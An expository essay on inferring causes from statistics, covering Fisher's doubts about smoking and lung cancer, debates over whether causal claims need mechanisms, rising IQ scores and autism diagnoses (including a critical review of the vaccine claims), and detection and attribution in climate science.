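Ronald Fisher, who had helped to reconcile Mendel's genetics with natural selection, accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but doubted that smoking was the cause. He suggested that some people might inherit genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In that case, giving up cigarettes would not reduce their risk of the disease.

Fisher had some evidence for half of this. In a 1958 letter to *Nature* he reported on the smoking habits of German twins. The two twins had clearly different habits in 12 of 51 identical pairs, but in 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. Identical twins share all their genes, so this suggested that genes influence smoking. He also pointed out that in the 1950 study, the patients with lung cancer were slightly less likely than the others to say that they inhaled. (Fisher smoked a pipe and advised the tobacco manufacturers,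 but neither fact makes the argument wrong.)

Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959, partly with arithmetic. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. Let p be the share of smokers with the trait and q the share of non-smokers with it. If b is the risk for a person without the trait, the average risk is b[1 + p(k − 1)] for smokers and b[1 + q(k − 1)] for non-smokers. The ratio between them is

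R = [1 + p(k − 1)] / [1 + q(k − 1)].

As k increases, R gets closer to p/q but never reaches it. So however deadly the trait is, it can explain a ninefold risk only if it is more than nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. If 12% of non-smokers have the trait, more than 108% of smokers would need it, which is impossible. Even if every smoker had it, R could not exceed 1/0.12, or about 8.3.

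A rarer trait could still explain the difference in risk, but if 5% of non-smokers and half of all smokers had it, it would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 161. The conditions are stricter for heavy smokers, because a trait could explain their 24-fold risk only if fewer than about 4% of non-smokers had it.

The argument does not rule out a trait that explains part of the association, and it assumes that researchers measured the ninefold risk correctly. But it turned a vague possibility into a numerical claim that Fisher's supporters would have had to defend, and nobody had found a trait that fit it. The trait would also have to be more common in people who smoked more, and less common in those who gave up. A genetic trait also could not explain the rise in deaths, because a population's genes hardly change in 25 years.

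Later research showed that Fisher was right that genes influence both smoking and lung cancer, but that he greatly overestimated their effect. In 2008 several teams found a common genetic variant linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer, but each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 30%. Hjelmborg and colleagues tested his idea directly in *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking* (2017), a study of about 115,000 Nordic twins. In identical pairs where only one twin smoked, the smoker's risk of lung cancer was about five times the other's, although both had the same genes. There were few such pairs, so the true figure could be from about 2 to 14.

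### From tar to DNA

In 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger, working in the United States, painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice. About 44% of the mice developed skin cancer, while mice that received only the solvent did not. The experiment showed that the tar could cause cancer in mice, which is like showing that the suspect in Hodge's dead rabbit example was able to kill. It couldn't show that the tar in smoke caused cancer in human lungs, and critics rightly objected that smokers do not put concentrated tar on their skin. Chemists also found benzo[a]pyrene in the smoke, a substance they already knew could cause cancer in animals.

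*Preferential Formation of Benzo[a]pyrene Adducts at Lung Cancer Mutational Hotspots in P53*, published by Denissenko, Pao, Tang and Pfeifer in 1996, provided a detailed mechanism. Enzymes turn benzo[a]pyrene into a more reactive chemical, which sticks to guanine, one of the four "letters" of DNA. When the cell copies its DNA, it can copy the damaged letter incorrectly, creating a permanent mutation. If this happens in P53, a gene that normally helps stop damaged cells from dividing, the cell may go on to form a tumour.

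The researchers treated human cells with the reactive chemical and mapped where it stuck to P53. It stuck most strongly at three places, where mutations in lung cancers are also especially common. An inherited tendency to smoke would not explain this match, so the evidence favoured direct damage by the chemical over that rival explanation. However, smoke contains dozens of other substances that cause cancer, and benzo[a]pyrene causes only part of the damage.

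Governments and doctors had acted before this. *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis* (Wilde, 2022) quotes a 1962 report by the Royal College of Physicians in London. The report considered Fisher's explanation and concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer "in the ordinary sense". It recommended educational campaigns and limits on smoking in public places.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

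The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that researchers normally have to show two things to establish a causal claim in medicine. They have to show that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, even among people who are alike in every likely confounder, and that some mechanism connects them and can account for the correlation. This might seem to imply that the physicians concluded too quickly.

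Their main reason is that correlations arise in many ways. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) lists among them confounding, chance, and two things that happen to increase over the same years, as coeliac disease and HIV did. Evidence about mechanisms can help to distinguish between these. For example, two large studies found that certain cancers were more common among the heaviest users of mobile phones. The International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for any mechanism weak and considered chance or bias the more likely explanation.

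Williamson discusses a randomised trial that Leonard Leibovici published in 2001. In 2000, someone prayed for half of a group of patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, and the records showed that this half had gone home sooner. Leibovici meant the paper as a joke, but he did randomise the patients. Doctors who relied on trials alone would therefore have to take the result seriously. Anyone who also considers mechanisms can reject it, for the same reason that physicists doubted the faster-than-light neutrinos.

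New evidence about a mechanism can also change a verdict in the other direction. In 2002 the same cancer agency found only limited evidence from human studies that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. Some years later the human studies had hardly improved, but the agency accepted the acid as a cause because laboratory work had shown much more about how it acts.

Aspirin seems to be a counterexample, since doctors knew that it relieved pain long before they knew how. Williamson replies that researchers need to show only that some mechanism exists, not how it works. Statistical studies can sometimes show this by themselves. If there are enough good, independent studies, most of them point the same way, the effect is large, and researchers have excluded chance, bias and confounding, then some mechanism must connect the two things. If researchers also know which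 came first, they know which is the cause. He adds that studies rarely meet all these conditions. The evidence on smoking in the early 1960s came unusually close.

### Leaving the box closed

Broadbent calls the opposite approach the "black box" stance. Its followers treat a disease like a sealed box, studying what goes in and what comes out without waiting to learn what happens inside. Doll himself later recommended this approach, with the epidemiologist Richard Peto, for finding environmental causes of cancer.

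Broadbent mainly argues against requiring researchers to identify a mechanism before they accept a cause. He points out that modern epidemiologists still find Semmelweis's evidence strong, although they reject his account of decaying matter that spoils the blood, so the mechanism cannot be what makes the evidence good. Russo and Williamson had noted that doctors accepted Semmelweis's claim only when they had the germ theory. Broadbent asks whether they meant this as a description of what doctors did or as a standard doctors should have followed. If it is a description, the doctors may simply have been wrong. If it is a standard, the startling result is that, had nobody ever discovered germs, it would still be rational today to dismiss Semmelweis, however many hospitals had tried disinfecting hands and seen deaths fall.

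He also argues that the demand for a mechanism would never end, because any mechanism consists of smaller causal steps, each of which would need a mechanism of its own. As an everyday example of knowing a cause without knowing its mechanism, he notes that the Turks have known for centuries that water makes the drink raki go cloudy.

Relying on a black box, where the mechanism is unknown, can mislead. Studies once seemed to show that hormone replacement therapy reduced heart disease, and health authorities acted on them until later studies found the opposite. But a known mechanism can also mislead. Researchers had described in detail how acid causes stomach ulcers, and many dismissed the idea that a bacterium was involved because they thought none could survive in the acid. The bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, turned out to be the reason many patients had too much acid.

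Broadbent is closer to Williamson than this suggests. He thinks that "smoking causes lung cancer" means, in part, that some mechanism connects the two, and that researchers can have good evidence for this without knowing what the mechanism is. Most of Broadbent's objections no longer apply to Williamson once he asks only for the existence of a mechanism. Fiorentino and Dammann take a similar position to Broadbent's from within epidemiology in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*. They hold that evidence of both kinds is often enough to establish a cause, but deny that both are necessary.

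Wilde thinks smoking remains a problem even for the milder version. He argues that doctors had established by 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer, since the measures they proposed would otherwise have been inappropriate. But he thinks they had not established that a mechanism existed, because population studies reveal very little about a mechanism's details. This reason is weak, because Williamson's argument by elimination doesn't depend on those details. A better objection would be that the studies had not excluded every other explanation, but that would count equally against the claim that smoking was a cause.

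Another philosopher, Donald Gillies, had proposed solving the problem by weakening the thesis so that a mechanism only has to be plausible, meaning that general background knowledge supports it. Smoking passes this test easily, because smoke reaches the lungs and contains chemicals of a kind that can cause cancer. But Wilde points out that this creates a new difficulty for anyone who thinks, as Russo and Williamson do, that a causal claim implies a mechanism. If doctors have established the claim, they must also have established whatever follows from it, including that a mechanism exists, so a merely plausible mechanism would not be enough.

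Wilde's solution is to separate what people need before they accept a causal claim from what they can conclude afterwards. Before they accept it, the mechanism need only be plausible. Once they know that smoking causes lung cancer, they have also established that some mechanism exists. He offers this as one option and does not claim to have proved it. The position is consistent, but using the existence of this mechanism as further evidence against smoking would count the same studies twice. The 1996 experiment on P53 could serve as further evidence because its result did not depend on Doll and Hill's figures.

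## Repeated measurement: rising IQ scores and rising autism diagnoses

Measurements can rise for decades while the thing they measure stays the same. The instrument may drift, as the sunken post did. People may also widen the definition of what they count, test a different population, or look harder for cases, as doctors with better X-rays probably did during the recorded rise in lung cancer. IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, and autism diagnoses have risen since the 1980s. Both increases are far too large to be due to chance, but researchers still argue about how much of each reflects a change in people.

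### Three points a decade

Publishers of IQ tests try out each new edition on a sample of the population and set that sample's average at 100, so ordinary scores don't show any general improvement. James Flynn, a political philosopher in New Zealand, measured the improvement by collecting studies in which the same people had taken an older test and a newer one. If a group averages 106 when scored against a sample from 20 years ago and 100 against a new sample, the population's average has risen by 6 points in 20 years.

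In 1984 Flynn published his American results, drawn from 73 studies of about 7,500 people aged 2 to 48. Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect* quotes his conclusion that the average had risen by 13.8 points over 46 years, or 3 points a decade. In 1987 he reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation in 14 countries.

Average scores on the SAT, a college admission test, were falling during the last part of Flynn's American series, partly because a wider range of teenagers had begun to take it. Dutch military records largely avoid this problem. *Rising Scores on IQ tests* (American Scientist, 1997) reports that the Netherlands gave all 18-year-old men the same test of abstract reasoning every year, and that their average rose by about seven points a decade.

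Later researchers have confirmed Flynn's rate. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined results for almost 4 million people in 31 countries. They found gains of about 2.8 points a decade on full tests, 4.1 on reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and 2.1 on acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites two large meta-analyses that found a rate of about three points a decade, but adds that the rate has varied over time.

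Psychologists can correct for the gains without knowing what caused them by subtracting about 6 points from a score based on 20-year-old norms. American courts have disagreed over this correction in death penalty cases. The Supreme Court barred the execution of people with an intellectual disability in 2002, and an IQ of about 70 or below is part of the usual definition.

### Does a score mean the same in both generations?

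Flynn writes in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that his results created a dilemma, because either children today are far brighter than their parents or IQ tests are, at least in some circumstances, poor measures of intelligence. At a gain of 3 points a decade, the average person in 1900 would have scored about 70 by the norms of 2000, but few people believe that half the population then had an intellectual disability.

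A simple model separates the two possibilities. An IQ test has several parts, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles with shapes. A person's score on one part is

x = t + kA + e,

where A is the ability that the whole test should measure and k is how strongly this part depends on it. The term t is the score we would expect when A is zero, and e covers luck and everything else. Psychologists call a test measurement invariant across generations if t and k are the same in both (stricter versions also require the same scatter in e). Equally able people then get the same score on average, whichever generation they belong to.

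Suppose instead that t rises, perhaps because children have practised that kind of puzzle at school. With k unchanged,

change in average score = change in t + k × change in average A.

This is the problem of the sunken post again, with one equation and two unknowns. But the other parts of the test provide more equations. Suppose three parts have k equal to 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and A rises by 5. Their averages should rise by 5, 4 and 2.5. If they rise by 5, 4 and 9, the extra 6.5 points on the third part must have come from something other than A. (Researchers build capability indices for AI models from many benchmark scores in a similar way, so they face the same question.)

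Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked five intelligence tests in this way. They used new Dutch data for three of them, including 1967 and 1999 scores on an adult test, and reanalysed other researchers' published results for the remaining two. They concluded that measurement invariance between generations was untenable. On some parts of the tests, people from one generation outscored equally able people from the other by about the same amount at every level of ability.

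So we can't treat the whole gain as a rise in the abilities that the tests should measure, though a rise in A may account for some of it. People did get better at answering the questions, and being good at abstract puzzles may be useful in itself. Beaujean (2014) makes the more modest point that comparing averages without examining the test itself gives only preliminary evidence about the size of the gains and what they consist of.

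American data show the same unevenness. *To g or Not to g?* compares scores from 1,187 children who took three versions of a well-known test between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose clearly across generations, but the gain on each part was not proportional to how strongly that part reflected general ability. Scores on the puzzle-like parts rose more than a proportional model would predict, and scores on the verbal parts rose less.

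### What raised the scores, and what lowered them?

Researchers have proposed that IQ scores rose because of better nutrition, medical care and schooling, smaller families, less lead in the blood and more practice at taking tests. Most of these changed over the same decades, so timing does little to show which of them caused the rise. Flynn emphasised habits of thought. He argued that someone in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while someone today would say that both are mammals. This explanation fits the uneven gains, since a habit of sorting things into abstract categories would help more with some questions than others.

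In several countries, scores later stopped rising or began to fall. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* points out that diminishing returns could explain why the gains stopped. For example, once nearly every child eats well and goes to school, there is little left to improve, though this can't explain why scores would fall.

Norway provides the best evidence about the fall, because almost all its young men took the same kind of military test. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers among men born between 1962 and 1991. Brothers share parents and most of their family background, so subtracting one brother's score from the other's removes whatever they share. Some explanations predict that the decline should disappear in this comparison:

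| Proposed cause of the decline | Would it make a younger brother score lower? |
|---|---|
| Lower-scoring parents have more children | No |
| More immigrant families | No |
| Changes in schools, media or health | Yes |
| Questions that have become dated | Yes |

(Any such comparison has to allow for birth order, because later-born brothers tend to score slightly lower anyway.)

Bratsberg and Rogeberg found that differences between brothers reproduced the rise, the turning point and the fall in IQ scores. This counts strongly against the first two explanations in the table. But it doesn't identify the mechanism, because schools, media, health and the test itself could all affect brothers differently.

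The test itself is a plausible cause of the fall in Norwegian scores. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of research, describes a sharp decline in arithmetic and vocabulary scores in Norway from the mid-1990s. Some researchers attribute it to calculators and other digital tools, and to outdated vocabulary questions. The review also cites a recent study suggesting that changes in the test's properties explain the Norwegian scores better than changes in intelligence. Comparing brothers can't rule this out, because the test is a few years older when the younger brother takes it.

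### How diagnoses can triple while autism stays the same

Doctors diagnose autism from a child's development and behaviour, as there is no blood test or scan for it. The number of recorded cases therefore depends on who sees a doctor and what the doctor looks for.

In a hypothetical region with 100,000 children, 1%, or 1,000, are autistic in both 2000 and 2020. In 2000, doctors have diagnosed 30% of the autistic children, or 300, so the recorded prevalence is 0.3%. By 2020, they have diagnosed 90% of the autistic children, or 900, so it is 0.9%. Recorded prevalence has tripled, although autism is as common as before.

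If doctors make no false diagnoses,

recorded prevalence = true prevalence × share of cases diagnosed.

The two recorded figures would be the same in a region where true prevalence rose from 1% to 3% and doctors diagnosed 30% of cases in both years. Researchers could tell the two regions apart by examining random samples of children in the same way in 2000 and 2020, including children whom nobody had referred to a doctor.

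The share of autistic people who are diagnosed can't exceed 100%, so if it starts at 30%, better diagnosis can multiply the recorded figure by at most about 3.3. A larger increase would require more autism, a wider definition of autism or more false diagnoses.

### From one in 150 to one in 31

The official American figures come from a network run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The latest report, *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), found that one in 31 eight-year-olds at the network's 16 sites had a record of autism in 2022, compared with one in 36 in 2020 and one in 150 in 2000. That is almost a fivefold rise in 22 years. If better diagnosis alone explained the rise, with no change of definition, the 2000 count could have included no more than about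 21% of autistic children.

But the counting method changed too. Until 2016, clinicians read descriptions of children's behaviour and could count a child no doctor had diagnosed. Since 2018, the network has counted children who have a recorded diagnosis, a diagnostic code, or a place in special education because of autism. The sites have also changed, and they don't represent the whole country.

Shaw and colleagues therefore compared the five sites whose boundaries and records were the same in 2020 and 2022. Recorded prevalence at those sites still rose by 22.8%. Lyons-Weiler (2026), in *What Public Health Wants You To Think About the Increase in Autism*, a blog post critical of health officials, argues that anyone who attributes the whole increase to better diagnosis must account for this. He is right that new sites did not create the rise, but doctors at the same five sites could still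 have changed how they diagnose autism.

The differences between places suggest how much those habits matter. In 2022 the recorded rate was 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, and 53.1 at the site in San Diego, California, a gap larger than the national rise since 2000. Hundreds of paediatricians in the San Diego area had trained to screen children early. Shaw and colleagues say research hasn't shown that living in certain communities increases a child's risk of autism. In Puerto Rico, where officials had pushed for earlier diagnosis since 2017, the recorded rate was 47.2 per 1,000 among four-year-olds but 26.4 among eight-year-olds.

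*Trends Over Time in the Prevalence of Autism* (Furnier, Gangnon and Durkin, 2025) breaks down the American rise in autism diagnoses by how well children managed everyday tasks such as dressing and talking to others. Between 2000 and 2016, autism with mild or no difficulties in these tasks rose from 5.1 to 17.6 per 1,000 children, while autism with moderate to profound difficulties fell slightly, from 1.5 to 1.2. The researchers had expected a rise at every level. Doctors are more likely to miss mild cases, so the result is consistent with improved diagnosis, but the researchers add that therapy may have moved some children into the milder group. About a third of the children had no score for everyday skills, so the researchers estimated it statistically.

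*Autism phenotype versus registered diagnosis in Swedish children* (Lundström and colleagues, 2015) came closer to repeating the same measurement. It used a telephone questionnaire in which parents described the behaviour of nearly 20,000 twins. Among children born between 1993 and 2002, the share with autistic symptoms stayed about the same, while diagnoses in the national register rose steadily. Parents' standards might have shifted over those years, but a large real increase should still have shown up in their answers.

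### How much of the Danish rise came from the register?

Danish doctors adopted new diagnostic criteria in 1994, and in 1995 the national psychiatric register began to include patients who visited a clinic without staying in hospital. *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Hansen, Schendel and Parner, 2015) estimates how much of the rise in autism diagnoses came from these two changes. The researchers followed all 677,915 children born in Denmark from 1980 to 1991. A child born in 1980 was about 15 when clinic visits entered the register, while one born in 1990 was about 5, so the researchers could compare how often children received a diagnosis at the same age before and after each change.

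| Change | Share of the rise explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New criteria alone | 33% | 0–70% |
| Clinic visits alone | 42% | 14–69% |
| Both together | 60% | 33–87% |

The first two shares add up to more than the third because the changes came a year apart and their effects overlap.

Recorded diagnoses rose about fivefold over this period, to 1% of children, according to Science News' *Increase in Denmark’s autism diagnoses caused by reporting changes*. If they started at 0.2%, the rise was 0.8 percentage points. Removing 60% of that rise leaves an increase from 0.2% to about 0.5%, and the interval puts the final figure between 0.3% and 0.7%.

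Some of the remaining 40% could come from growing awareness among parents and teachers, and some could come from a real cause that nobody has identified, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much autism truly increased. In Aarhus University's *Altered diagnosis has led to growth in autism*, Parner said that researchers should keep looking for the factors behind this remainder.

### From a rising count to a cause

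American officials have often skipped this step. In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, compared one in 31 with a 1970 Wisconsin survey that found fewer than one autistic child in 10,000. WBUR's *What 25 years of CDC data on autism tells us* (2025) quotes him as saying that "something is causing it", and President Trump as concluding that the cause must be "artificial". Yet American psychiatrists did not classify autism separately from schizophrenia until 1980, so the two figures cover very different groups of children. Kennedy also described profoundly disabled children when he spoke of the rise, although Furnier and colleagues found no increase in the more severe group up to 2016.

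Some people who reject Kennedy's explanation don't deny a real increase in autism. In CBS News' *Autism rate rises to 3% of children in CDC study*, the doctor Céline Gounder attributed part of the rise to wider definitions and more active searching for cases, but thought autism itself had probably become more common too.

Canada's public health agency was more cautious. Western Standard's *Autism diagnoses in Canada surge to 2.25%, federal agency baffled* reports the agency's figures, which show diagnoses rising from 0.14% of children and young people in 2001 to 2.25% in 2024. The agency listed awareness, wider criteria and early detection as possible reasons, but said that how much they contributed was unknown. It also said no credible evidence linked vaccines to autism. These statements are consistent, because researchers can test one proposed cause without being able to explain the whole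 rise.

A CDC survey of parents found that reported autism rose by 42.4% between 2019–2020 and 2023–2024. The Defender, an outlet critical of vaccines, covered the survey in *Autism Rates Surged More Than 40% Between 2019-2024*. The article quotes the researcher Cynthia Nevison, who complained that the survey gave no strong evidence that earlier detection and awareness explained the rise. Her criticism is fair, but another commentator in the article, Toby Rogers, suggested vaccine mandates and new vaccines as an explanation because they had also changed during those years, and the survey gave no evidence for that either.

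### Testing the vaccine explanation

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that linked autism to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. According to CNN's *Autism Fast Facts* (2026), an investigation later found that he had altered or misrepresented information about the children, and the journal retracted the study. Even if the information had been accurate, a study of 12 children with no comparison group could not have shown that the vaccine caused autism.

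The rise in diagnoses made the idea seem more plausible. Britain had introduced MMR in 1988, and doctors recorded more and more autism over the next decade. But nobody knew how large the real increase was, if there was one. As late as 2004, Smeeth, Cook and colleagues noted in *Rate of first recorded diagnosis of autism and other pervasive developmental disorders* that earlier studies had been smaller, had left out girls or related conditions, or had not used a national sample.

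Researchers could test whether the MMR vaccine explained the rise in autism diagnoses without settling whether the rise was real or an artefact. Kaye and colleagues (2001) used the records of British family doctors to compare boys born in each year from 1988 to 1993. Recorded autism by the age of five rose from 8 to 29 per 10,000, while more than 95% of children in every birth year had received MMR. Because nearly all the children had received the vaccine in every birth year, it could not have caused a near fourfold rise.

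This comparison would not reveal an effect that was the same every year. To detect one, researchers had to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children, as Hviid and colleagues (2019) did for 657,461 Danish children born between 1999 and 2010. Vaccinated children received autism diagnoses at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). Both groups appeared in the same register over the same years, so changes in record-keeping should have affected them about equally.

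One test of another vaccine theory was much weaker. Some campaigners blamed thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. Denmark stopped using it in childhood vaccines in 1992, and Madsen and colleagues (2003) reported that autism diagnoses kept rising afterwards. *Methodological Issues and Evidence of Malfeasance in Research*, a hostile critique, objects that the Danish register began to include clinic visits in 1995, which would have raised the count even if autism was becoming rarer. The objection is sound, and Hansen and colleagues later showed how much that change mattered. Madsen and colleagues had partly addressed it by reporting a similar rise among hospital inpatients alone. But the new diagnostic criteria of 1994 could have affected inpatients too, so the Danish trend is poor evidence for or against the thimerosal theory.

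In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. A study can limit how large an effect might be, but it can't rule out an arbitrarily small one. The upper end of the Danish confidence interval for MMR is a 2% increase in risk, while recorded autism in the United States has risen by almost 400% since 2000.

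## Statistical attribution: how climate science separates detection from cause

Researchers studying autism in Denmark could estimate how much of the rise came from changes to the register because they knew when it had changed. Climate scientists have a harder problem because greenhouse gases have built up gradually for more than a century while the Sun, volcanoes and air pollution also varied, and nobody can rerun that century without emissions. They have therefore developed a standard procedure that first tests whether the climate changed more than it would have by itself, then estimates how much each cause contributed.

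### How the definitions changed

The IPCC's third report set out the procedure in a chapter by Mitchell, Karoly and colleagues (2001), *Detection of Climate Change and Attribution of Causes*. They defined detection as showing that an observed change is significantly different from what natural internal variability can explain. Internal variability means fluctuations the climate produces on its own, such as El Niño, when the surface of the tropical Pacific warms for a year or so. They added that detection "does not necessarily imply that its causes are understood".

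To attribute a change to a combination of human and natural causes, researchers had to show that:

1. internal variability alone was unlikely to have produced it;
2. it was consistent with the estimated effect of that combination;
3. it was not consistent with other physically plausible explanations that left out important parts of the combination.

The first condition is detection, so under these rules nobody could attribute a change without detecting it. The fourth report kept the same conditions. The IPCC's *What are Climate Change Detection and Attribution?* (2007) defined detection as the process of showing that the climate has changed in a defined statistical sense "without providing a reason for that change".

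A guidance paper in Stocker, Field and colleagues (2010), *IPCC Expert Meeting on Detection and Attribution Related to Anthropogenic Climate Change*, redefined attribution as evaluating "the relative contributions of multiple causal factors to a change or event". This allowed for several causes at once, and for a single storm as well as a long trend. Detection required a small probability that internal variability had produced the change, for example less than 10%. Attribution still required detection, but the detected change could be in a "closely associated" variable instead of the one being explained.

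The IPCC's *Annex VII (Glossary)* (2021), from its sixth report, has almost the same definitions, but its entry for attribution no longer mentions a need for detection. The entry also requires "an assessment of confidence", where the 2010 paper required statistical confidence. The IPCC uses "confidence" to mean a judgement about the quality and consistency of all the evidence, so a significance test alone can't establish it.

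### Is the warming real, and is it unusual?

Many apparent changes in the temperature record come from changes in how temperature was measured. A weather station may move from a city roof to an airfield. If its readings jump by half a degree that year and those of neighbouring stations do not, researchers treat the jump as an artefact and remove it. Sailors once measured sea temperature by hauling up water in canvas buckets, and the water cooled by evaporation before they could read the thermometer. Later ships measured the water in their engine intakes, which gave slightly warm readings. Without a correction, the switch would look like ocean warming. Researchers therefore raise the old bucket readings, which reduces the estimate of long-term global warming.

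Corrections can be wrong too. In 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz showed that another group's satellite record of lower-atmosphere temperature used the wrong sign when correcting for orbital drift, which had changed the time of day at which the satellites passed over each place. Fixing the mistake raised the group's warming trend by about 40%.

Researchers next estimate how much the climate varies on its own. Thermometer records are too short to give a good estimate of this variation over decades, and they include any human influence. So researchers usually run a climate model for many centuries while holding greenhouse gases, solar output and volcanic activity constant. In an invented example, they divide such a run into 50-year pieces and find that the temperature change over a piece has a standard deviation of 0.15 °C. An observed warming of 0.6 °C in 50 years would be four standard deviations,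 far more than the climate's own variation would be likely to produce.

The weakness of this argument is that the model may fluctuate too little. If the true standard deviation were twice as large, 0.6 °C would be only two standard deviations, and chance would produce that much warming about 2% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues reported that, in studies using real data, internal variability still could not account for the recent changes when its simulated size was at least doubled.

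### The fingerprint regression

Detecting the warming leaves the Sun and greenhouse gases equally open as explanations. To separate them, researchers work out how each cause should change temperatures in different places, at different heights and at different times. They call each expected pattern a fingerprint, and usually derive it by changing one cause in a climate model. They then find the mixture of fingerprints that best matches the observations:

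observed change = β₁ × pattern₁ + β₂ × pattern₂ + … + natural variability.

Each β is the scaling factor by which researchers must multiply the model's expected pattern to fit the observations. "Natural variability" here means only internal variability, because the Sun and volcanoes have their own patterns.

Suppose there are two possible causes and two measurements, one in the lower atmosphere and one in the stratosphere, which starts roughly 10 to 15 km up.

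| | Observed | Expected from greenhouse gases | Expected from a brighter sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower atmosphere | +0.82 °C | +0.8 °C | +0.2 °C |
| Stratosphere | −0.80 °C | −1.0 °C | +0.2 °C |

If we leave out variability for the moment, the two rows give

0.82 = 0.8β₁ + 0.2β₂

−0.80 = −1.0β₁ + 0.2β₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1.62 = 1.8β₁, so β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.5. Greenhouse gases account for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 °C of the warming in the lower atmosphere, and the Sun for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 °C.

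Internal variability makes both factors uncertain. If it shifts each measurement independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the 95% interval is about 0.75 to 1.05 for β₁ and −0.2 to 1.2 for β₂.

Mikiverse Science's *Detection and attribution of climate* (2013) describes the usual tests, which compare these factors with zero and one. The interval for greenhouse gases excludes zero, so the observations are hard to explain without the gases, and researchers would say they had detected the gases' influence. The interval also includes one, so the size of the effect is consistent with the model's prediction. The Sun's interval includes both numbers, so its effect may be exactly what the model predicts or may be zero. Consistency with one is therefore weak evidence when the interval is wide. If a factor's interval ran from 1.6 to 2.4, its influence would be detected, but either the model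 would be underestimating the response or the analysis would be missing another cause with a similar pattern.

With two equations and two unknowns, the fit is always exact, so this example cannot reveal a missing cause. Real studies use measurements from many regions and decades, so the regression leaves a remainder. Researchers compare it with the variability in the model's undisturbed runs. The IPCC does not consider an analysis credible if the remainder is implausibly large.

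They also give more weight to places where the climate normally varies little. Chen, Rojas and colleagues (2021), in *Framing, Context and Methods*, note that the tropics have warmed less than most regions but show the change more clearly, because temperatures there vary less from year to year.

### Why the stratosphere matters

Data from the lower atmosphere alone give the example one equation with two unknowns. Greenhouse gases alone would fit the warming there if β₁ were about 1.03, and the Sun alone would fit it equally well if β₂ were 4.1. But a solar effect that large would also have warmed the stratosphere by 0.82 °C, and the stratosphere actually cooled by 0.80 °C.

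The patterns differ because a brighter sun would warm the stratosphere, while more carbon dioxide cools it. The stratosphere gets most of its heat from ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet sunlight. Carbon dioxide there mainly radiates heat away to space. Nearer the ground, carbon dioxide absorbs heat rising from the surface and sends some of it back down.

| Cause | Lower atmosphere | Stratosphere |
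|---|---|---|
| More greenhouse gases | Warms | Cools |
| Brighter sun | Warms | Warms |
| Large volcanic eruption | Cools for a year or two | Warms for a year or two |
| Loss of ozone | Changes little | Cools |

The stratosphere has cooled since regular measurements began, which is strong evidence against the Sun as the main cause of the warming below. But the cooling doesn't by itself measure the effect of greenhouse gases, because some of it, especially in the lower stratosphere, came from the loss of ozone, which industrial chemicals destroyed in the late twentieth century. Mitchell and colleagues also noted that natural influences had probably pushed towards cooling over the previous two decades.

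Patterns that resemble each other are harder to separate. Aerosols, tiny particles and droplets that come partly from burning coal, mostly cool the surface by reflecting sunlight. Their pattern is partly the reverse of the greenhouse pattern, so a regression can often fit the data about as well with strong greenhouse warming and strong aerosol cooling as with less of both.

### How much warming have people caused?

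In 2001 the IPCC said only that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Its sixth report estimated how much the Earth had warmed and how much of that warming people had caused. The Earth's surface was 1.06 °C warmer in 2010–2019 than in 1850–1900, with a range of 0.88 to 1.21 °C, and the best estimate of human-caused warming was 1.07 °C.

| Cause | Likely contribution |
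|---|---|
| All human influences together | +0.8 to +1.3 °C |
| Greenhouse gases | +1.0 to +2.0 °C |
| Other human influences, mainly aerosols | −0.8 to 0.0 °C |
| Sun and volcanoes | −0.1 to +0.1 °C |
| Internal variability | −0.2 to +0.2 °C |

People caused about all of the observed warming. Greenhouse gases alone would probably have caused more, but aerosol cooling offset some of their effect. Scientists are more certain of the total human contribution than of its parts. The range for the total is half as wide as the range for greenhouse gases, because a study that overestimates greenhouse warming tends to overestimate aerosol cooling too, and the errors partly cancel.

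### Is the argument circular?

Climate models supply both the fingerprints and most of the estimates of natural variability. If modellers had built them on the assumption that greenhouse gases cause warming, and adjusted them until they reproduced twentieth-century warming, the models' agreement with the record would prove little. Judith Curry and Peter Webster, two American climate scientists, made a version of this objection in 2011. The cooling effect of aerosols is uncertain, and they argued that modellers could choose values that gave the right temperature curve.

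A model that exaggerates greenhouse warming can still match the observed global average temperature if it also exaggerates aerosol cooling, so a match is weak evidence that the model has either effect right.

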